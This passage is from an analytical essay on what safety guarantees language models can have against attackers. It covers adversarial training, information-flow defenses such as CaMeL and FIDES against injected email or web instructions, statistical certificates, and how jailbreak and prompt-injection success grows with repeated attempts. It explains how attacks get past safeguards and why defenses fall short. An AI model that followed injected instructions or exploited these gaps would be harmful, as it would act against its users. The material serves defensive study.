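1. Fix a prompt, and let M be the highest score that any reply to it can get.
2. A defender who always gives a reply with score M averages M, and no strategy can average more. The equilibrium strategy therefore averages exactly M.
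3. If it gave positive probability to any reply with a lower score, its average would fall below M. So every reply in its support scores M.
4. The fallback scores at least 0, so M is at least 0 and all these replies are safe.

This is a sure guarantee, because no possible reply is unsafe, whatever prompt the attacker sends. The proof doesn't use the attacker's reward, so the result holds however well the attacker plays, for any defender that always picks a top-scoring reply and always has a safe reply available.

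This independence is useful because researchers disagree about how to reward an attacker. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against giving the attacker whatever the defender loses, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which would teach the defender little about safety. They instead reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. Wen and colleagues' theorem holds under either reward.

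The scores used in training also fit the theorem's definition of safety. A safe reply earns 1 point and an unsafe one loses 1. The defender also gains half a point for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer, and loses half a point for choosing wrongly. A safe reply therefore scores at least 0.5 in total and an unsafe one at most −0.5, so the sign of the score always matches the verdict of the judge model, Qwen3Guard, though that verdict can be wrong.

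A model that samples from its full softmax distribution cannot play this equilibrium strategy, because its support contains every finite reply, including the unsafe ones. It can only come close. Suppose that, for some prompt, every unsafe reply scores at least g less than M. If unsafe replies have total probability u, the average score is at most M − gu. A model whose average is within ε of M therefore gives an unsafe reply with probability at most

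ε / g.

In the training game, refusing a harmful request scores 1.5 and complying harmfully scores −1.5, so the gap g is 3. If a model's average score is 0.03 below the best average, it complies harmfully with probability at most 0.03/3, or 1 percent.

If developers could train softmax models with an arbitrarily small shortfall on all prompts at once, safety would be limit-sure but not sure. Developers would be in the same position as the player with an endless list of ever safer actions, none of them risk-free. A single trained model has a fixed shortfall, so it can offer at most a bounded positive guarantee.

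Even that requires a single limit on the shortfall that holds for every prompt, whereas training reduces the average shortfall over the training prompts. An average shortfall of 0.03 could mean a 1 percent risk on every harmful request, or perfect behaviour on 99 percent of them and certain failure on the rest. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the failing prompts would succeed every time.

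Some training methods move the ideal itself away from sure safety. The game of Paulus and colleagues includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The optimal defender in such a game gives each reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(R / β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. No finite reward makes this zero. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give a certain safe reply and a certain unsafe one, and their rewards differ by 2. At the optimum, the unsafe reply is about two billionths as likely as the safe one if β is 0.1, and about a seventh as likely if β is 1. Even perfect training would leave it possible.

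The models in the experiments so far fail because training stops far short of the optimum. The penalty can hardly explain these failures. Wen and colleagues set it to zero, and Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which a reward difference of 1 would reduce the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Their method, MAGIC, approximates it by training the attacker and the defender in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other. The table gives the attack success rates they measured for Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training, and for a version of the model trained by Liu and colleagues.

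| Attack | Original model | Liu and colleagues' training | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguised prompts (WildGuardTest) | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Fixed disguised prompts (WildJailbreak) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Automated rewriting of prompts (PAIR) | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Automated search for attack strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Attacks over several turns (X-Teaming) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

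MAGIC lowers every rate, and the model still answered 96.8 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. But if the trained model were playing the equilibrium strategy and the judges used in testing agreed with the one used in training, every entry in the last column would be zero. The rate in the last row is so high partly because it counts an attack as successful if any of ten strategies works. Even so, MAGIC does best against fixed prompts and worst against attacks that adapt to the model, as one would expect if the remaining failures come from prompts that the training attacker seldom produced.

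### Rules that a program enforces around the model

A program that checks an agent's actions can make some events impossible, however likely the model is to request them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this approach for agents that read untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools to call and how data should move between them.
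2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program.
3. When a step needs information from an untrusted source such as an email, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against a security policy.

An instruction hidden in an email can't change the plan, because the plan comes from a model that never reads the email. The instruction might still change a value that the plan uses, such as the recipient's address, and the tags are meant to catch this. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the same separation to systems of several agents, where injected content can reach one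 agent through another's output.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) state more exactly what such a system can guarantee. Their agent, FIDES, labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Derived data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

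Before each tool call, a program can enforce two rules. Only trusted data may influence a consequential action, such as sending an email, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's top email to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, the program treats everything the model requests as untrusted and blocks any attempt to send an email.

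The block works even if the injected text completely controls the model. No transition in the game leads to a state where untrusted text has caused an email to go out, so the defender surely avoids that state, even if the attacker can try forever.

In this simple form, the rule would also block the summary the user wanted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model refers to by name without seeing its contents. A quarantined model can then write the summary. The policy can require the decision to send the email and the choice of recipient to be trusted, while allowing the message text to depend on untrusted emails. The attacker can no longer redirect the email but may still be able to falsify the summary.

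Costa and colleagues also prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two databases differ only in their secret entries, applying the tool operations from one run of the agent to both must leave their public entries identical, so that no secret is copied directly into a public place. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The result still holds under random sampling, because one can fix the random draws in advance and apply the proof to each series of draws.

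Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts one supplier when a secret budget is high and another when it is low, anyone who sees the choice learns something about the budget. The timing and size of network messages can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because closing them would in effect stop the agent from writing anything public after it had read anything secret.

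The guarantee also depends on trusted parts. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the models themselves are trustworthy. The labels must also be right. If a tool marks a public web page as trusted, the program lets through instructions hidden there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL's version of Python has features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a language designed for security. Any fault in the checking program could add a transition that the proof left out, like the overlooked timeout in the office-assistant example.

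Developers can also allow exceptions. FIDES can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an untrusted document, and a policy may let the answer influence a consequential action. This limits the attacker to one bit of influence, but that is enough to trigger a payment if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when it ran with suitable policies. Without policy checks, all the agents Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, were vulnerable. With the checks on and OpenAI's o1 as the model, FIDES completed 16 percent more tasks than a basic agent. The attack results match the theorem because the deployed program enforces the rule that the proof describes.

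But the rule covers only tool calls. FIDES normally treats replies to the user as harmless, so it doesn't stop a user from obtaining dangerous instructions through a jailbreak. It also can't prevent the model from misunderstanding a trusted request and taking a permitted action that the user didn't want.

### Certificates with a confidence level

When harm depends on the meaning of a reply, developers may have no reliable rule to put into code. They can still use samples to bound its probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to repeated replies to a single fixed prompt. If none of n independent replies is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of harm is

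1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 harmless replies and 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.53 percent.

The 0.53 percent is a bound on how often the model will reply harmfully to this prompt. The 99 percent is the test's confidence level, which means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 99 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability of a harmful reply. A confidence level is therefore not a probability of safety within the game and can't serve as a grade of guarantee.

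If the bound is correct, the model has a bounded positive guarantee of at least about 99.5 percent for one reply to this prompt. Up to one test in a hundred may produce an interval that misses the true value, and the tester can't tell from the result whether this is one of those tests. The certificate also doesn't account for an attacker, because the tester chose the prompt.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a model with safeguards: the true risk stays below a calculated bound with probability at least 1 − δ. It can also certify several configurations together and keep the chance of wrongly approving any of them at or below δ. Without this joint limit, a developer who tests 20 unsafe configurations, each with a 1 percent chance of wrongful approval, could have up to a 20 percent chance of approving at least one. The bound comes from conformal methods, which generally assume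 that future cases resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't.

Adding attacks to the test doesn't fully solve this problem. *Lumos* (2025) certifies the probability of a safe reply when a prompt comes with a randomly chosen jailbreak. With 50 sampled jailbreaks per prompt, the probability for Llama-3.2-3B was between 0.60 and 1 on one prompt and between 0 and 0.56 on another. These ranges are wide, and they apply only when the jailbreak is chosen at random. An attacker who knows which jailbreak works best would use it every time.

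A lower bound on the probability of harm can be proved without a confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a method that steers the model towards harmful replies by changing its internal activations, then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful replies it finds. Missed replies could only raise the total, as with the truncated tree of Kapoor and colleagues, so the bound holds even if the steering works badly. If the search finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of harm on that prompt is at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, as long as the judge classified those replies correctly.

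## What happens to a guarantee when the attacker can try again

A certificate may state that a model replies harmfully to a prompt at most 0.53 percent of the time, but that limit applies to a single reply. An attacker can usually ask again, and a bounded positive guarantee for one attempt can fall toward zero over many. How quickly it falls depends on whether the attacker's chance of success stays the same across attempts and whether the attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

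### A fixed chance adds up to certainty

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, although the attack itself gets no better. If each independent attempt succeeds with the same probability p > 0, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With unlimited attempts, the attacker therefore succeeds with probability 1, as in the office-assistant game with unlimited retries.

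At the certificate's limit of 0.53 percent, 100 attempts would produce at least one harmful reply with probability 41 percent, and 1,000 attempts would do so with probability 99.5 percent. Halving p roughly doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs for an even chance of success. That number is about 0.69/p, which is 69 attempts if p is 1 percent and about 690,000 if p is one in a million.

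A developer who can cap the number of attempts at k can use a simpler bound of k × p on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. If p is at most one in a million for every attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is at most one in 10,000.

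But the cap has to cover everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on safety tests released with the model, notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. A product can therefore face millions of attempts even if each attacker acts only once.

### When the chance falls with each attempt

Each failed attack might reveal a fault that the developer can repair, making the next attack less likely to succeed. Whether this protects the system depends on how fast the probability of success falls from one attack to the next.

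Number the attempts from n = 2, and let attempt n succeed with probability 1/n². The first attempt then succeeds with probability 1/4, the next with 1/9, and so on. The defender survives attempt n with probability

1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)(n + 1) / n².

Multiplying these for all attempts up to N, almost everything cancels:

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × … × (N − 1)(N + 1)/(N × N) = (N + 1) / (2N).

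This approaches 1/2 as N grows. The defender survives forever with probability 1/2, although every single attempt has some chance of success.

If attempt n instead succeeds with probability 1/n, starting from n = 2, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same as the stopping probabilities of the model whose replies end almost surely but have infinite expected length. The defender survives through attempt N with probability 1/N, which goes to zero, so a breach is now almost sure, though it may take very long. The thousandth attempt has only a one in a thousand chance, but the probability that at least one of attempts 1,001 to 2,000 succeeds is still 1/2, and the same is true of attempts 2,001 to 4,000.

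In general, let attempt n succeed with some probability pₙ below 1, independently of the others. The defender has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite:

1. If the sum grows without limit, the defender's chance of surviving goes to zero, for the same reason that a reply almost surely ends when its stopping probabilities add up without limit.
2. If the sum is finite, only finitely many of the pₙ are greater than 1/2. The defender survives all of those attempts with some positive probability.
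3. For x between 0 and 1/2, 1 − x is at least 4⁻ˣ. The defender therefore survives all the other attempts with probability at least 4⁻ˢ, where S is the sum of their chances. This is positive too.

The sum of 1/n² is finite and the sum of 1/n isn't.

With the 1/n² sequence, a developer who can harden the system before the first attack, so that attempts start later in the sequence, can bring the probability that the defender survives forever as close to 1 as they like. This would be a limit-sure guarantee. For example, if the first attempt the system faces is number 1,000, the defender survives forever with probability 999/1000.

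A real product probably couldn't achieve this, because the chance of harm on each attempt would have to keep falling forever. A frozen model with fixed safeguards has only finitely many states. As long as harm stays reachable, an attacker who plays well can reach it within a certain number of steps with a probability that never falls below some fixed positive number. Such a system can survive endless attempts only by reaching a state from which harm is impossible, such as a closed account. A developer who keeps patching changes the game, but patches can introduce new faults, and attackers improve too.

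### Attempts that share a cause

The multiplication is exact even without independence if pₙ is the chance that attempt n succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. A tester who replaces this chance with the success rate of a fresh attempt is assuming independence, and the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose a developer tosses a coin and permanently installs either a filter that blocks a certain attack every time or one that lets it through every time. To someone who doesn't know the result, any single attempt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 99.9 percent. The actual chance is 50 percent, whether the attacker tries ten times or a million, because if the first attempt fails, the blocking filter is installed and every later attempt will fail too.

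Greedy decoding has the same effect on an attacker who only repeats a prompt, since the reply never changes. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because each attempt is more likely to work than the one before.

The defender can learn too. Anthropic describes its own tests as permissive because the attacker gets many attempts, while in real use repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a permanent ban with probability d. An attempt then ends the contest with a success (probability p) or with a ban (probability (1 − p)d), and otherwise the attacker tries again. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

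p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 0.2 percent and the developer catches one failure in ten, the attacker has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding before being banned. The ban turns almost-sure harm into a bounded positive-probability guarantee of safety, but only if the attacker can't come back. With 100 fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 86 percent.

### One hundred answers to the same request

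The simplest way to try again is to resend the same request unchanged. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They also restricted sampling to the more likely tokens, with top-k set to 40 and top-p to 0.9.

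When the model gave one answer to each of the 50 requests, none counted as a success under any of three automatic judges. When it gave 100 answers to each, a request counted as a success if at least one answer passed. The success rate was then 100 percent under the refusal-phrase check, 80 percent under a trained classifier, 50 percent under Qwen3 and about 42 percent under the manual review.

Even a small chance of a harmful answer can explain the rise from no successes to half. If each answer to every request had about a 0.7 percent chance of being harmful, about half of the requests would succeed within 100 answers. With only one answer to each of the 50 requests, there would still be about a 71 percent chance of no successes. These figures are only illustrative. The requests surely differed, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a rate over 100 answers doesn't reveal the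 chance per answer.

A judge's mistakes accumulate just as harmful answers do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 of them is 63 percent. Some of the answers in this experiment were incoherent text that contained words from the request, so the 100 percent figure is too high as a measure of useful harmful answers. The 50 percent figure may also include some incoherent answers.

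Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion", meaning that it may make harmful answers rare but not impossible. A user who makes one attempt may not notice the difference. Over unlimited independent attempts, a system that only suppresses harmful answers will almost surely give one, while under exclusion, safety remains sure.

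They call this a hypothesis, because some of the extra successes could be incoherent answers that got past the judge. Training can't exclude any finite reply from a model that samples from its full softmax distribution, so the general point needs no experiment. The experiment helps show how large the remaining chance is. If the manual review is right, the chance was large enough to show up within 100 answers for about 21 of the 50 requests, despite truncation. The other requests may have had much smaller chances, or truncation may have reduced some of them to zero.

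### Testing the formula on system cards

Developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, so the independence formula can be compared with measurements on much stronger models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100.

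An attempt means different things in different tests. For the Opus 4.5 figures, the security company Gray Swan used attacks that human red-teamers had written in a public competition. Anthropic says Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. An extra attempt therefore seems to mean another attack from the collection rather than a repeat of the same one. The newer benchmark for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a similar source.

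In Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5, the attacker got a fixed number of attempts in each scenario. The attackers had refined their methods by interacting with models, in one case only with earlier models. The rate per attempt in the table is an average over all attempts, and the measured figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Opus 5 ran without extra safeguards and with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting.

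| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by independence | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, collected attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, collected attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, collected attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
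| Claude Opus 5, writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction. The gap is small for Opus 5 on the collected attacks, where the rate of 0.2 percent is rounded. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 percent, which would give predictions between 2.2 and 3.7 percent. Rounding therefore explains much of that gap, though not quite all of it, and it can't explain the larger gaps. Anthropic calls the later Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

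The Opus 4.5 figures need more caution. Anthropic published one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that also included direct attacks and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which its numbers describe. A few months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported only 16.5 percent for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. That chart covers indirect attacks in 19 scenarios, and Anthropic had meanwhile corrected faults in the benchmark's grading. The 63 percent figure may therefore depend heavily on the choice of attacks and the grading. But the same flattening appears throughout the table, so it is unlikely to be specific to one chart.

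It also appears when each attempt is another answer to the same prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a jailbreak that wraps requests in a science-fiction story succeeded against the model Vicuna-7B on 32 percent of requests with one answer and 66 percent with five. If each answer had independently had a 32 percent chance of success, the rate with five would have been 85 percent.

### Easy cases fall first

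The last row of the table shows most clearly where the gap comes from. Opus 5 faced 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, or 2,800 attempts in all. About 15 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54 percent, but all of them were in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

Differences of this kind always put the curve below the prediction. If one case has a 20 percent chance of success per attempt and another has none, the average is 10 percent, for which the formula predicts 65 percent after ten attempts. The attacker actually breaks the first case with probability 89 percent and never breaks the second, for an average of 45 percent. The same holds for any mixture because (1 − p)ᵏ is convex in p, so the average probability that all k attempts fail is never smaller than the formula gives for the average p. The independence formula therefore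 gives an upper limit when applied to an average rate, as long as the attempts within each case are independent and equally likely to succeed.

A safeguard can therefore lower the average success rate of attacks without reducing the number of scenarios an attacker eventually breaks. In the coding test, adding detectors for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer with extended thinking, Anthropic reported that safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2 to 9.1 percent. But the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 85.7 to 92.9 percent. This difference is one scenario in 14 and could be chance, but the safeguards clearly didn't protect many scenarios against repeated attempts.

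Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how individual cases combine into such a curve. Earlier researchers had found that the average success rate after k attempts often follows a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of cases that are still unbroken. Under a power law, ten times as many attempts always divide that share by the same factor. This is odd, because the formula for independent attempts predicts a much faster, exponential fall.

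Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed data on repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For each prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts. Only the average failure rate declined slowly, because some prompts had tiny success rates and kept the average up long after the failure rates for the other prompts had fallen.

An example with invented rates shows how this works. Suppose the cases' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability that k attempts all fail is then

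∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1),

which is a power law with b = 1. After 99 attempts, 1 percent of the cases are still unbroken. If every case had a success rate of 1/2, the share would be 1/2⁹⁹.

To an observer who doesn't know which kind of case is under attack, the chance of success seems to fall from 1/2 on the first attempt to 1/3 on the second if the first has failed, then to 1/4, and so on. This is the 1/n sequence from before, but here the chance falls because the easy cases have dropped out. Nobody has repaired anything, and no case has become harder. A falling success rate during a test is therefore poor evidence that the defence is learning.

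Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the number of cases with success rate p varies like pᵇ⁻¹ for small p. The smaller b is, the more the cases cluster near zero and the more slowly the average changes. This also explains why the curve for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Attackers broke the model on every prompt within the number of attempts they had, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average.

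### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers in 2026 about whether the power law is real. Feng and colleagues model the prompts' success rates with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, which makes the average follow a power law when the number of attempts is large. Halder and colleagues report that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli argues that there is no fixed power law and that the exponential comes from testing on too few prompts.

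In Biroli's model, each prompt has a barrier E, and a random variation of the prompt succeeds with probability e⁻ᴱ on average. The barriers roughly follow a bell curve across prompts. Very high barriers are therefore too rare to produce a power law, and the exponent b rises slowly as the number of attempts increases.

Biroli tested this with 400 harmful prompts and up to 10,000 variations of each. For one small Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share by only about 20% at an exponent of 0.1, but by 99% at an exponent of 2. Biroli's formula, fitted to the first 100 variations, also predicted the results at 10,000 better than a power law did.

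Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the finite number of prompts in a test set. For each prompt, the chance that the attacker has still not broken it falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Once the attacker has almost certainly broken every prompt except the hardest, the curve reflects only that prompt, so it is exponential too. In random subsets of the prompts, the change to an exponential curve came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the test set and not on the model.

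The case against a fixed exponent looks strong for the models Biroli tested, but they had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and it remains open whether the largest commercial models behave the same way. Most of the variations added random noise to the model's numerical inputs, which an outside attacker can't do, but an additional test with altered characters supported the same structure. The choice of automatic judge also mattered a lot. A human audit agreed with only 14 percent of one judge's "harmful" verdicts and 79 percent of the other's, but the exponent drifted under both.

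The dispute has little effect on the grade of guarantee, because the distributions that Schaeffer and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Biroli use all give every prompt a success rate above zero. Under any of them, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually breaks every prompt, and the researchers disagree only about how long this takes. The models assume that no prompt has a success rate of zero, and their fit to the data doesn't prove this.

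### What a levelling curve can show

If some cases are closed, with a success rate of zero, the curve can never reach 100 percent. As k grows, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, goes to zero for every case with p above zero and stays at 1 for every case with p = 0, so the average success rate rises towards the share of cases that aren't closed. A curve that has levelled off at 63 percent might mean that 37 percent of cases are safe however many times the attacker tries.

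The Opus 4.5 figures fit this reading very well. If each attempt has a 7.46 percent chance of success in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the other 37 percent, the overall success rate is 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34.0 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after 100. These rates almost exactly match those The Decoder reported.

But the three figures would be the same to one decimal place if the hard cases had a success rate of one in 100,000 instead of zero. The table shows how the readings diverge later, assuming attempts within each case are independent.

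| Attempts | Hard cases closed | Hard cases at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 86.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.0% | Almost 100% |

If attacks on the hard cases can never succeed, the defender has a sure guarantee in more than a third of all cases. If each attempt on a hard case has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the attacker has an almost-sure guarantee in every case. The three published numbers are consistent with both possibilities.

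Repeated attempts can measure an attack's success rate only to a limited precision. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a finite sample can't resolve success rates smaller than one divided by the number of samples. In Biroli's experiments, none of the 10,000 variations succeeded for up to 43 of the 400 prompts under the stricter labels. Biroli treats these results as lower limits on the prompts' barriers, since the data can't show how high the barriers are or whether some are infinite.

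A curve can also level off because the attacker has run out of new attacks. On a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks, it must level off. Once the attacker has tried the whole list, the unbroken cases resist those attacks, but a new attack might break them immediately.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 operating a computer show that a model can resist repeated attacks in one test and still fail a stronger one. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, the model resisted an adaptive attacker in all 14 scenarios, through 200 attempts in each. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a stronger version of the test. Anthropic reports that, with the model in the same configuration, 28.0 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 78.6 percent of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

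Evidence that a route to harm is closed has to come from how the system works. In the office-assistant game, the coded check closes the route because no transition leads to the harm, and a developer can verify this without attempting an attack. If only a model's tendency to refuse prevents the harm, a flat curve is better read as evidence that the attacks tried so far have a very small success rate.

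## What a finite number of tests can establish

When every attack in a long test fails, the system may be unbreakable, or attacks may succeed too rarely for the test to have caught one. A single successful attack, by contrast, proves that harm is possible.

### One failure counts for more than any number of clean tests

Suppose a tester sees a system produce an output and confirms that it is harmful. The play that led to the output was possible under the defender's strategy, so the system isn't surely safe. It isn't almost-surely safe either, because sure and almost-sure safety coincide when every step comes from a finite list. The tester doesn't need to know how likely the output was or reproduce it.

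This refutation does not rule out the lower grades. A system that stays safe with probability 99 percent per attempt has a bounded positive guarantee, even though it will sometimes fail. The refutation also applies only to the tested version. If the developer repairs the fault, the old version's outputs, harmful or harmless, no longer count as evidence about the new version.

Harmless outputs can't prove sure safety unless the tests cover every case, because a system that can fail may also produce a long run of them. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each attempt, it has a 99 percent chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. If the system uses greedy decoding and nothing else in it is random, a tester could in principle cover every case by sending every possible prompt once, but there are far too many prompts to do this in practice. If the system samples its replies,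 even sending every prompt once wouldn't be enough, since a prompt that got a harmless reply may get a harmful one when it is sent again.

For reachability objectives, a finite test can't even refute an almost-sure guarantee. A monitor that hasn't detected an intruder after 1,000 rounds may still eventually detect it with probability 1, because the guarantee has no deadline.

### The bound from tests without a failure

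Tests that find no failures can still support an upper bound on how often the system fails. Let p be the probability of failure in each test, and suppose the tests are independent.

1. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. At 95 percent confidence, the tester rejects every value of p that would make this result less than 5 percent likely.
3. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
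4. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to a 1975 discussion in the medical literature and explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. The single-prompt certificates described earlier use a slightly larger bound, about 3.7/n at 95 percent confidence, because they split the permitted 5 percent error between an upper and a lower limit.

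The table gives the number of clean tests a developer needs to rule out a given failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra tests, but lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. No finite number of tests brings that bound to zero, so passing every test can support at most a bounded positive guarantee.

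### The browser test of Claude Opus 5

For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3 percent. A system that failed at this rate would have a 90 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 new scenarios. This count is therefore not enough to support The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

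Anthropic built the 129 test environments by hand and kept them out of the model's training. It chose them so that the model would always see the attack, in a screenshot or when reading the page. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per scenario, and a program inside each environment checked whether the injected instruction had worked.

The zero applies to Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for browsing. Auto mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't. The older Claude Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed once in 1,290 attempts. That failure rules out sure safety for the older system, but the difference between one failure and none could easily be due to chance.

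A reader might want to count 1,290 attempts for Opus 5 too, which would lower the bound to 0.23 percent. That would be right only if ten attempts in one scenario told the tester as much as attempts in ten different scenarios. Statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size of

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of attempts, m is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario. If the attempts are independent, ρ is 0 and all 1,290 count. If every attempt in a scenario has the same result, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 129.

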